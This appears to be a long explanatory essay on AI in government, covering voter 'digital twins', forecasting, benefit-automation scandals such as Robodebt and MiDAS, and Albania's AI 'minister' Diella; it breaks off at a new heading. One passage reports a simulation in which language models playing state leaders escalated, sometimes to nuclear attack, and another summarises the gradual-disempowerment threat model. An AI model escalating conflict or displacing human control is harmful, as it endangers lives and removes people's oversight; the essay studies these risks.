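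The best model was right 76.7% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also tended to beat a simple rule that assumes left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's, so their predictions reflected something about people's opinions that party loyalty misses. These were small or early models, and current ones would probably do better.

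But the models had only a general description of each volunteer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that more personal information made little difference to accuracy. Its digital twins were right 74.8% of the time with detailed information about the person they imitated and 74.6% of the time with only basic demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. Random answers scored 62.9%. A young graduate in Rio who disagrees with most young graduates there might therefore get a twin that votes like the others.

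The errors would matter less if they cancelled out, but in the Brazilian study they were uneven. Every model predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and people who had been to college more accurately than those who had not. Suppose a town has 480 liberals, who all support a proposal, and 520 conservatives, who all oppose it. If every citizen's twin is right 75% of the time, 490 twins vote for the proposal and 510 against, so it still fails. But if the twins are right 80% of the time for liberals and 70% for conservatives, 540 vote for it and 460 against, so it passes although most of the town opposes it.

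The models were more useful for filling gaps in a survey. Gudino and colleagues asked only some of the volunteers and had a model predict the other answers. The combined data gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. A government could use this method to learn more from a small poll. But the volunteers included more liberals than conservatives, and the estimates cover only those 267 people, not Brazilians in general.

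*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) extends the idea of AI twins from citizens to parties. Gudiño-Rosero gives AI agents the parliamentary records of Swiss lawmakers and has agents from the same party deliberate, to see whether they cover a wider range of the party's views than its official communications do. A party's twin is harder to check than a citizen's, because researchers can compare a citizen's twin with what that person chose, while a party's position has to emerge from its members' disagreements.

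Both kinds of twin start from preferences that people already have. In Brazil, the volunteers also chose between proposals that politicians had written, so the experiment could not show whether a model would have detected that many of them wanted something neither candidate had offered.

### Forecasts and crises

Governments also need forecasts, which are unusually easy to score because they can be checked against what happens. ForecastBench, a continuing comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects probability forecasts from people and language models for future events, including elections, conflicts and economic changes. Each forecast's score is its squared error, so a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better. In October 2025, people with outstanding forecasting records scored about 0.08 on average, and the best language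 model scored about 0.10. The models had been improving steadily and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the gap may well have closed.

Political decisions need a harder kind of forecast, one that covers what would happen under each option. New York's board has to know what would happen at $9 and at $15, but it can charge only one price at a time. If it picks $9, nobody finds out whether the forecast for $15 was right. A good record of forecasting elections and wars is therefore some reason to trust a system's forecasts of policies, but it is indirect evidence.

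An AI can also foresee consequences and still act badly on them. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis. The models reasoned in sophisticated ways about threats and credibility, but threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and a few games included a strategic nuclear attack. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw.

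This is a good reason not to put such a model in charge of a nuclear arsenal, but it is weaker evidence about how AI would govern. Nothing indicated to the models that real cities would be destroyed, and they may have imitated leaders from history books and thrillers in their training data. Newer models may also behave differently. Casting a model as one side's leader in a nuclear crisis comes close to prescribing its goals. A model with the same knowledge, cast as a mediator, might have looked for a way to defuse the crisis.

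### What the experimenters had already decided

These studies have weakened several parts of the epistemic case against AI. Innerarity argued that algorithms need problems in clear categories, but the Habermas Machine works from ordinary paragraphs. Koster's system found a rule that fits none of the standard theories of fairness, so AI can do more than pick from a list people have drawn up. The tax planners coped with people who change their behaviour in response to policy, at least in simulation. AI forecasting has also improved a great deal. Anyone who argues that AI cannot govern because it cannot understand what people say, or foresee what they will do, now has to explain these results.

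These experiments did not test whether AI can choose goals well, so they do not show that it is bad at choosing them. Zheng's planner did not have to decide how much productivity to give up for equality, because a formula had already set the trade-off. The Habermas Machine did not have to decide whether a group should agree. Koster's system came closest to working without a fixed goal, since the players were free to prefer any outcome, but it could not have concluded that a minority deserved protection from the vote.

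The experimenters also decided whose interests counted. The four players in Koster's experiment divided money that affected nobody else, and the 100 simulated workers had no children and no neighbours across a border. Political disputes often start with people the existing arrangement leaves out, such as the New Jersey commuters who pay New York's toll but cannot vote on it.

Researchers could try to test this part of politics by giving a town council and an AI system the same budgets, accident reports and letters from residents, but no goal, and asking each what the town should do next. A current language model would give an answer, and it might be a good one. But the researchers would have to choose people to judge the two answers, and a judge who cared most about road safety would probably score them differently from one who cared most about rents.

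## What automated government systems have done in practice

Governments have used software for years to make decisions about benefits, debts and fraud. Almost all of these decisions are administrative, so they are only indirect evidence about machines in politics, but they do test the institutional account. When a system failed badly enough, investigators could make officials hand over their emails and explain what they had known. If the main obstacle to automated government is how organisations work, those records should show failures that better software would not have prevented.

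### Robodebt and the averaging error

"Robodebt" was the nickname of a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015, to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It used simple arithmetic and no AI. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the department worked from a figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method:

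1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax office data.
2. Divide it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. Compare the average with what the person reported for that fortnight.
4. If the average is higher, invite the person to prove that the report was right.
5. If the person does not prove it, demand the money back.

A woman might earn $1,000 a fortnight in a cannery for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and claim benefits for the next 13, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing.

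| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | $1,000 | $0 | $13,000 |
| What averaging shows | $500 | $500 | $13,000 |

The tax office's total and her reports are both correct. But the average spreads her wages over the whole year, so she appears to have earned $500 in each fortnight when she reported no income. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The computer then calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, and she gets a demand for $2,600 that she does not owe. The average is too low for the months when she worked, but this doesn't cancel the error, because she claimed no benefits then.

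Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. Officials had used it before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay was regular. The new scheme made it the default for people whose work was often casual or intermittent. The department planned 866,857 interventions reaching back to 2010–11, so someone who wanted to correct the average might need five-year-old payslips. If a person did not respond, the scheme's rules let the average stand. In a 2015 trial, about 60% of people did not respond, far more than the planners had assumed.

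### Why it ran for four years

Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), found that officials had good reason to doubt the scheme before it started. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that in 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaged debts might not comply with it. It also reports that the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts that year with ones its staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed.

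Managers at Human Services dealt with the legal objection by rewording the proposal. They removed terms such as "smoothing" and "averaging". The paper that reached a cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed", and ministers approved the proposal.

By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many complaints, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice. They then sent it with newer advice that contradicted it, and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme between the two. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and both departments kept citing that conclusion.

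Other warnings had as little effect. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor sitting on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and it kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other recipients could not cite them. When a consultancy had almost finished a critical report, the department decided not to receive it. In 2018 Social Services paid a law firm for draft legal advice and never had it finalised. When two women challenged their debts in court in 2019, the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging.

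The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that the method did not comply with the law. The minister learned of this about five weeks later, and in November he announced that the department would stop raising debts from averages alone.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the automated Robodebt scheme, and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion, but according to the Attorney-General's Department, the scheme saved about $406 million and cost about $971 million to run and unwind, a net loss of $565 million.

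Compensation has added to the cost of Robodebt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and approved a new settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the new compensation at $475 million, on top of about $112 million that group members received in 2022. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the new sum, according to SBS. No payment makes up for the worst of the harm. Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men affected by the scheme who later died by suicide.

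Very little of this happened because the department lacked information. It had its own figures showing that averaging got the amounts wrong, and Carney told it to use fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. A language model would probably have noticed the flaw in the cannery example within seconds, but tribunal members, charities and the department's own staff noticed it too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her managers and then emailed the head of the department.

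The law forbade the practice throughout, but institutional failures left it without effect for four years. The people who knew about the problem had reasons to keep quiet, and the people whose job was to check relied on what the department told them. The promised savings were already in the budget, and Holmes described staff who feared delivering bad news. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed a rushed timetable, pressure from above, and a branch that knew little of the law and did not properly involve the lawyers.

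The proposed remedies are mostly institutional too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that legal advice accompany proposals to cabinet, and that departments have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. By February 2026 the government had reported carrying out both reforms. The commission also wanted a general law on automated decisions, which Australia still lacks, and wanted agencies to open their algorithms to independent experts. It asked the government to consider a body to audit those algorithms.

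### The Netherlands and Michigan

The Dutch childcare benefits affair arose from both harsh repayment rules and automated risk scoring. For years the Dutch tax authority treated small mistakes as grounds for reclaiming a family's entire childcare benefit. A parent who had failed to pay a few hundred euros of her own share of the costs could owe tens of thousands. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and unlawful. It also found that the tax authority still held data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people in 2018. A parliamentary committee called its report on the affair *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned in January 2021. The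 state has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims.

Part of the problem was a lack of knowledge, since nationality is a poor guide to who has cheated. But the model only chose whom to check. Officials applied the all-or-nothing rule themselves, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. With a more accurate model, the same rule would have ruined a different group of parents. The law, as the court read it, therefore made things worse in the Netherlands, whereas in Australia the law supported the victims' case. The organisations in the two countries behaved similarly. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist inside the Dutch tax authority, wrote a memo saying that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it.

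Michigan came closest to full automation. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which could find people guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. If an employer's figures did not match a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. It also spread earnings evenly over a quarter, the same mistake as Robodebt's on a smaller scale. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 findings made by the computer alone, it reversed 93% of them. Roughly half of the findings in cases where staff were involved were also wrong.

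Of the three examples, MiDAS best illustrates an epistemic failure. A mismatch in payroll data does not show what someone intended, and an unanswered message shows even less. But the agency had also laid off hundreds of staff who might have noticed the errors, and penalties went into a fund that helped pay for the agency's administration. The constitutional right to due process applied throughout, but it helped the victims mainly afterwards, when they sued and the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million.

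The three scandals show how automation can fail, but they are a biased sample and almost no use for estimating how often it does, because systems that work correctly don't prompt inquiries. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, count the Australian and Dutch affairs among the widely cited failures, but also describe how little is known about other systems. In the Netherlands, only 5% of the AI systems that public bodies reported appear in the public register. France's family benefits agency at first refused to release its scoring code, arguing that this would "give fraudsters the keys".

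### Does a human reviewer help?

After each scandal, a common demand was to put a person back in charge of the decision. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on this idea. Some forbid decisions made by a machine alone, some protect an official's freedom to overrule it, and some require the official's part to be "meaningful". Green concluded from the research that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They often miss a system's errors, and they overrule it when it is right. He thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who supervises it. He would require agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. They would then submit that case to public review.

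The usual explanation is automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer too much. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three Dutch experiments, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made decisions about teachers' employment using a prediction that clashed with other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others were told it came from a human expert. People did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the experiments, the last of which involved 1,345 civil servants.

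Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find what they call selective adherence in their second experiment. The 904 participants were more willing to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a machine or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare affair, then in the news, had made the civil servants more careful. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody knows how long such caution would last.

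In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better.

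If that pattern holds, the case for using a reviewer to catch errors weakens as systems improve. This matches the earlier arithmetic about a governor who overrides a good system at random. A reviewer may still be worth having for other reasons, such as letting a claimant explain her situation to someone who can change the outcome. Most of these experiments also used older systems and short tasks, with nobody's job at stake.

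The last limitation may matter most. Participants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study had no backlog or manager, and they did not trust the algorithm blindly. This suggests that when real officials approve decisions without scrutiny, the cause may be their working conditions more than their psychology.

### How a review becomes a signature

Suppose a law says that no benefit debt is valid until an official approves it. If the agency's software proposes 6,000 debts a week and 20 officers have to approve them, each officer gets 60 cases a day, or eight minutes per case. Checking a case properly takes two hours, because the officer has to phone an employer and read old payslips, so each officer can properly check only four of the 60.

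An officer reviewing the software's proposals soon learns that her workplace rewards approval. Approving takes one click, while rejecting requires written reasons. Her manager can see the backlog but not the wrong approvals, most of which come to light only if a claimant appeals. After a year in which everyone has obeyed the law but nobody has actually decided a claim, the agency reports that its officers reject fewer than 1% of the proposals, cites this as proof that the software is accurate, and raises the quota.

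In Australia in 2017, after a public outcry, the minister had the department add a manual step before it calculated a debt from averages. This did not make the debts any more lawful, because the process itself was wrong and the person added to it worked from the same annual figure. In the following years, the department used averaging for 52% to 66% of the debts it calculated.

Statutory oversight duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act, try to prevent rubber-stamping by requiring trained overseers with real authority. Giving overseers enough time and independent information seems at least as important. An agency could also add known errors to the review queue and count how many its officers catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. A reviewer who approves nine out of ten planted errors is not providing effective oversight, even if the statute counts her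 as an overseer.

### From benefit claims to cabinet papers

Robodebt also included a political decision, made by ministers rather than a computer, to look for savings among people on benefits. The way they approved the scheme looks a lot like the officer's queue.

Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, presented it as one of 51 from his portfolio. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks and worked from finance department summaries, usually paying little attention to the attached papers. Holmes concluded that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him and three others. In its view, ministers had no time to re-examine what their departments had certified and had to rely on the process. It did find that two former officials had engaged in serious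 corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department and the other by misleading the Ombudsman.

Whichever view of Morrison is right, the episode shows that a cabinet decision can already be little more than a sign-off on what officials have prepared. If a language model wrote the summaries, ministers would depend on it as they did on those officials. Its summaries might well be more honest, and the people instructing the model could tell it to attach all contrary legal advice. But they could also tell it to leave out any mention of "averaging".

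In other respects, this record is a poor guide to automated political decisions. A payslip could prove that Robodebt's income averaging was wrong, but there is no comparable evidence for a decision about whose interests come first. A machine that made such decisions could therefore go wrong for longer before anybody proved it. But political decisions are also harder to hide. Robodebt sent people individual letters, and many of them assumed that they had made a mistake. If a machine tripled New York's toll overnight, every driver and the governor would know by morning. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters more.

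### Language models and American regulations

Writing regulations is partly administrative and partly political, since officials fill in what the legislature left open. In 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services used language software to find wrong references and misspellings in its rules. By 2025 there were much more ambitious plans for using software in regulation.

The Washington Post reported that July on a tool from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk. According to a presentation the newspaper obtained, the tool would sort through about 200,000 federal rules and pick out those the law did not require. DOGE expected the government could scrap about 100,000 of them and aimed to finish by January 2026. The housing department had already used the tool to reach decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks.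 An employee there said it had made several errors, marking correct wording as a misreading of the law. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

Scrapping 100,000 rules in six months would mean scrapping about 800 every working day. Lawyers were supposed to check the proposals, but at that pace they would be in the same position as the officer with her eight minutes. A safety standard that Congress permitted but did not require may also be well worth keeping, yet a tool that sorts rules by legal necessity would mark it for removal before any official sees the list.

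ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Staff at a demonstration heard that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and the department hoped to get from idea to finished draft in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, reportedly told colleagues, "We want good enough," and said they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. The department had already used Gemini on an aviation rule it had not yet published.

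Formally, this is the second degree of automation, in which the system drafts and people rework the text. The agency normally still has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and defend the rule in court. These steps offer some protection because they take time. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 also requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. An agency could argue that a draft falls outside this definition because an official signs the final rule. The strength of that argument would depend on how much of the draft the official changed, or even read, which outsiders cannot easily find out.

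Writing rules faster can be good, since rules often take years and people can die waiting for a safety standard. If Gemini wrote the routine 80% and experts spent the time they saved on the hard choices, the rules could be better than before. But Zerzan's remark suggests that the department wanted to use the time to produce more rules.

### Will organisations slow AI down?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both of these from adoption, which requires people to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to stay in control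 and to spend more and more of their work supervising AI.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition will gradually remove this check. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI does the work more cheaply, an organisation that keeps humans in its decisions falls behind one that doesn't. This can happen without any machine seizing power, because each replacement makes sense to whoever approves it, but together the replacements leave the state needing less and less from its citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might, like one funded by oil, have less reason to listen to its population.

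Mark and Morison report that only 37% of the 87 British government bodies that replied to a survey published in 2024 were using AI, although about 70% were piloting or planning it. This slow adoption fits the OECD's finding that few governments use AI in policymaking. But Mark and Morison also find that the United States, the European Union and China have all relaxed their rules since 2024 to favour innovation, despite starting from very different concerns. If governments are relaxing their rules because others are doing so, competition is already weakening the restraints on AI, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

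The benefit scandals suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument needs a condition. Organisations probably slow adoption reliably only where those who adopt a system also suffer from its mistakes. A factory owner who installs bad machinery loses money, so she has a reason to go slowly. The Australian department booked the savings in advance, while the cost of its errors fell on people with little money or influence. Organisational pressure led the department to launch the system before it was ready. The government eventually paid, but years later and mostly under other ministers.

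Kulveit and colleagues' argument also has a gap, because government agencies seldom compete directly. New York's drivers, for example, can't switch from the MTA to another agency with a faster algorithm. Agencies can still come under pressure to use AI in other ways. If lobbyists use AI to send an agency half a million detailed comments on a draft rule, its staff will need AI to read them, and may then need it to write the replies. States also compete in war and trade. But a state that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes won't necessarily stop serving them. Oil money has not made Norway a dictatorship, and much depends on what institutions a state had beforehand.

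Nobody can settle this dispute from the present record, because both accounts are consistent with slow adoption today and differ about what comes later. Agencies could provide better evidence by publishing how many machine-made proposals each reviewer approves and rejects per day. Rising approvals and falling rejections could mean either that reviewers were checking less carefully or that the system was improving, so agencies would also need to publish how many planted errors the reviewers caught.

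## AI ministers, cabinet advisers and candidates

The agencies that automated benefit decisions gave their software a lot of power but no political title. Albania's prime minister, the government of the United Arab Emirates and candidates in three countries have given AI a political role in name. People in both governments kept the legal power to decide, and the candidates would have kept it if they had won.

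### A minister for public tenders

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented his new cabinet at a meeting of his Socialist Party. The cabinet included Diella, an AI system that appears on screen as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. Diella was to make all decisions on public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. Rama said this would make tenders "100-percent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025).

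Even if Diella had done everything Rama promised, most of its decisions would have been administrative. Choosing between bids for a road means applying published criteria to particular offers. Deciding whether to build the road, and whether to prefer the cheapest bidder or one that employs local people, is more political. Rama's promise about tenders did not cover those decisions.

Diella had started work that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. It had since helped to issue 36,600 digital documents, a much easier task than judging bids for a motorway. ProPakistani's *Albania Appoints First-Ever AI "Minister" to Fight Corruption* (2025) pointed out that Rama had not explained how people would oversee the system or what would stop someone from manipulating it. Gazmend Bardhi, who led the opposition Democratic Party in parliament, called the appointment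 unconstitutional and said that the prime minister's "buffoonery" could not become law.

### What the president signed

The legal documents gave Diella a much smaller role than the announcement had. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister by decree on 12 September, and the cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described a new virtual ministry led by Diella. But the wording reported in JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) makes the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and gives Diella no powers of its own.

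Commentators have cited different articles of the constitution as the one that requires a human minister, but no single article states this requirement directly. In the English text on Constitute Project, a website that collects constitutions, Article 103 opens the post to "anyone who has the capacity to be a deputy", meaning a member of parliament. Article 45 gives the right to stand for election to citizens aged 18 or over. Together they require a minister to be an adult citizen, which rules out software. Other articles also imply that a minister is a person, since ministers swear an oath (Article 99), sign the cabinet acts they propose (Article 100) and run their departments under their own responsibility (Article 102).

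Changing these rules requires the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament, or 94 out of 140. The Socialists had won 83 seats in May 2025, so they could not have changed them alone. The decrees avoided the need for a change by giving the job to Rama. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reports that, when journalists asked, the president's office replied that the prime minister met the requirements of Articles 102 and 103.

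Rama took the same approach in parliament a week after the announcement. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, he let Diella address the members by video during his own speaking time, arguing that the decree had made it one of his responsibilities. The speech was already more modest than Rama's promises. Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament* quotes the avatar as saying it was there to help people.

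In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning assistants that would record debates and suggest replies, one for each Socialist member of parliament. This was another advisory role, the lowest of the four degrees of automation. A year later, the Constitutional Court described Diella as a tool for processing data in tenders, which is a much smaller role than making all the decisions.

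### The agency that built it

Albania's state IT agency, AKSHI, developed Diella. By Diella's first anniversary, prosecutors were investigating the agency for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). They suspect that the criteria in several large tenders favoured particular companies. A court has ordered AKSHI's former director to report to the authorities while the investigation continues, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Prosecutors were still investigating in October 2026, so these remain allegations.

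In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, Sula (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. This claim goes further than the allegations against the agency, which could be true even if Rama sincerely expected the system to reduce corruption.

The alleged method matters more than the irony for judging AI ministers, because if officials can tailor the criteria to a favoured company, a machine that applies them correctly will choose that company. Suppose an agency receives two bids for a new computer system. It gives the cheaper bid 100 points for price and the more expensive one proportionally fewer, then adds points for experience.

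| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €10 million | €7 million |
| Points for price | 70 | 100 |
| Points for experience | 100 | 40 |
| Total if price counts for 70% | 79 | 82 |
| Total if price counts for 50% | 85 | 70 |

An official can make Bid A win by setting the weight of price to half of the total score. The machine will then recommend spending an extra €3 million, and a check of its arithmetic will find no mistake. A better model would not prevent this if it only scored the bids.

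A tender can also favour experience for honest reasons, so a single tender is weak evidence of rigging. An AI system could be more useful if it compared thousands of past tenders and flagged criteria that only one company ever meets. But somebody independent would have to act on the warnings, and an agency under investigation for rigging tenders is a poor choice to run the system.

Automation could even make corruption easier. When many public bodies award their own contracts, a dishonest company has to influence each one separately, but if one system scores every bid in the country, the company needs to influence only the people who control the system's settings. An honest, well-supervised team could use the same control to clean up procurement, so the effect depends on who runs the system and who checks them.

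### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine Democratic Party members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages about Diella. They argued that Begaj had created a new kind of ministry and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or any law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority, which left the decrees in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026). The court published its full reasons on 9 November.

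The reasons mostly concern what the court may review and who may ask it to. One-fifth of the members of parliament can bring a case, and 39 is more than enough. But Article 131 of the constitution must also allow the court to hear that kind of complaint. The court's announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), considers three possibilities.

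The court can review *normative acts*, which set general rules. It held that the passages about Diella did not set general rules, because they concerned one person, Rama, and did not by themselves create new powers or structures. A decree allowing AI systems to run any ministry would probably have been easier to challenge on this ground.

The court can also settle conflicts over which public body holds a power, and the judges accepted that such a conflict can exist even if the bodies involved deny it. But the 39 members were not a party to any conflict, and the decrees had not taken away a power that belonged to them. This leaves a practical gap in the protection, because parliament and the cabinet were unlikely to complain if the decrees did take something from them. Rama's party had a majority in parliament, and Rama led the cabinet.

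Finally, the court can decide whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. This seems to be the members' best argument, since a computer program cannot meet Article 103. But the court held that Diella did not hold a constitutional office, regardless of its title in the decrees. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the full reasons, in which the court describes the virtual minister as an AI program without legal capacity, to which the eligibility rules do not apply. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. Aleksi (2026), in *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, adds that the court considered the prime minister entitled to create the platform and found that the platform exercises no public functions.

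The court declined to apply the rule that ministers must be people, on the ground that Diella is not a person. This reasoning may seem circular, but in the court's view Albania has no AI minister, only software that the government calls one.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the passages as unconstitutional. One reason to agree with them is that a title can influence people even if it has no legal effect. A junior official might hesitate to overrule something that the prime minister calls a minister.

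The court also held that the use of AI cannot change the constitutional order of public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that no technological tool can create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. The judges based this on the rule of law and the principle of legality, which requires public bodies to have a legal basis for what they do. Lawyers may disagree about how strictly the statement binds later courts, since the judges could have rejected the request without it.

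The principle is also hard to apply if Diella ranks the bids and an official signs the contracts. Diella only assists an official who reads the bids, but it replaces the judgement of one who signs without reading them, like the overloaded benefits officer. A losing bidder could cite the ruling in court, but would have to show that the official hadn't read the bids.

Parliament might try to solve this with a law like Australia's, which treats a computer's output as an official's decision. The ruling leaves unclear whether such a law would be an unlawful transfer of power or an acceptable way to keep someone responsible. Either way, Albania could let a system do much of the work on tenders without making it a minister.

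### An adviser in the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has promised less than Rama did, but its plan brings AI closer to fully political decisions. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. In September 2026 the government introduced a Cabinet AI Adviser. Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which governs the largest of the seven emirates, also uses an AI platform, and the federal government plans to give AI agents a wider role in its work.

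The cabinet had already approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025 to use AI in writing and revising laws. The government expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster. The system would track how laws affect the economy and the population, and suggest changes. Suggesting which laws to change is closer to politics than choosing between bids, because it helps to set the government's agenda.

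The adviser appears to have little formal power. The 2025 announcement described a system that would analyse the cabinet's decisions and give technical advice, but did not mention a vote or a power to issue orders. It also did not specify who would set the system's goals or whether ministers would have to justify rejecting its advice.

The rules for rejecting an AI system's advice could matter more than whether it has a vote. If ministers had to give written reasons only when they disagreed with the system, agreeing would take less work than disagreeing, as it does for the benefits officer who can approve a debt with one click. The system could then determine most decisions without a vote, while the minutes would record them as the cabinet's own.

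The Emirates has no political parties and no competitive elections for its government. The rulers of the seven emirates form the Federal Supreme Council, which is the highest authority. The 40-member Federal National Council is mainly advisory. Only half of its members are elected, by voters whom the rulers' offices select.

The UAE constitution still contains an obstacle to an AI minister, because ministers must be citizens. An amendment needs the approval of the Supreme Council and two-thirds of the votes in the Federal National Council, but the rulers appoint half of that council. The citizenship rule also protects people much less if nobody outside the government can invoke it, and no opposition party in the UAE can take the government to court as Albania's did. The Albanian members lost their case, but they forced the government to defend the decrees and obtained a ruling that limits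 what any future government can claim for AI.

AI has nevertheless remained an adviser in the Emirates, and the law is probably not the main reason. Rulers who can choose their ministers have little to gain from one they cannot dismiss or overrule. They may also doubt that the technology is ready, and public announcements do not show which reason matters more to them. But more capable AI would not by itself give them a reason to hand over their power.

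If the UAE's rulers handed political decisions to an AI system, less would change for citizens than in a democracy. An AI system that replaced an elected parliament would take away people's power to vote out their lawmakers, which Emiratis do not have now. Their government already justifies its rule largely by how well it performs, so it has a particularly strong reason to adopt a system that delivers results. Fewer people would also be in a position to object if the system treated a political question as a technical one.

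### Three candidates

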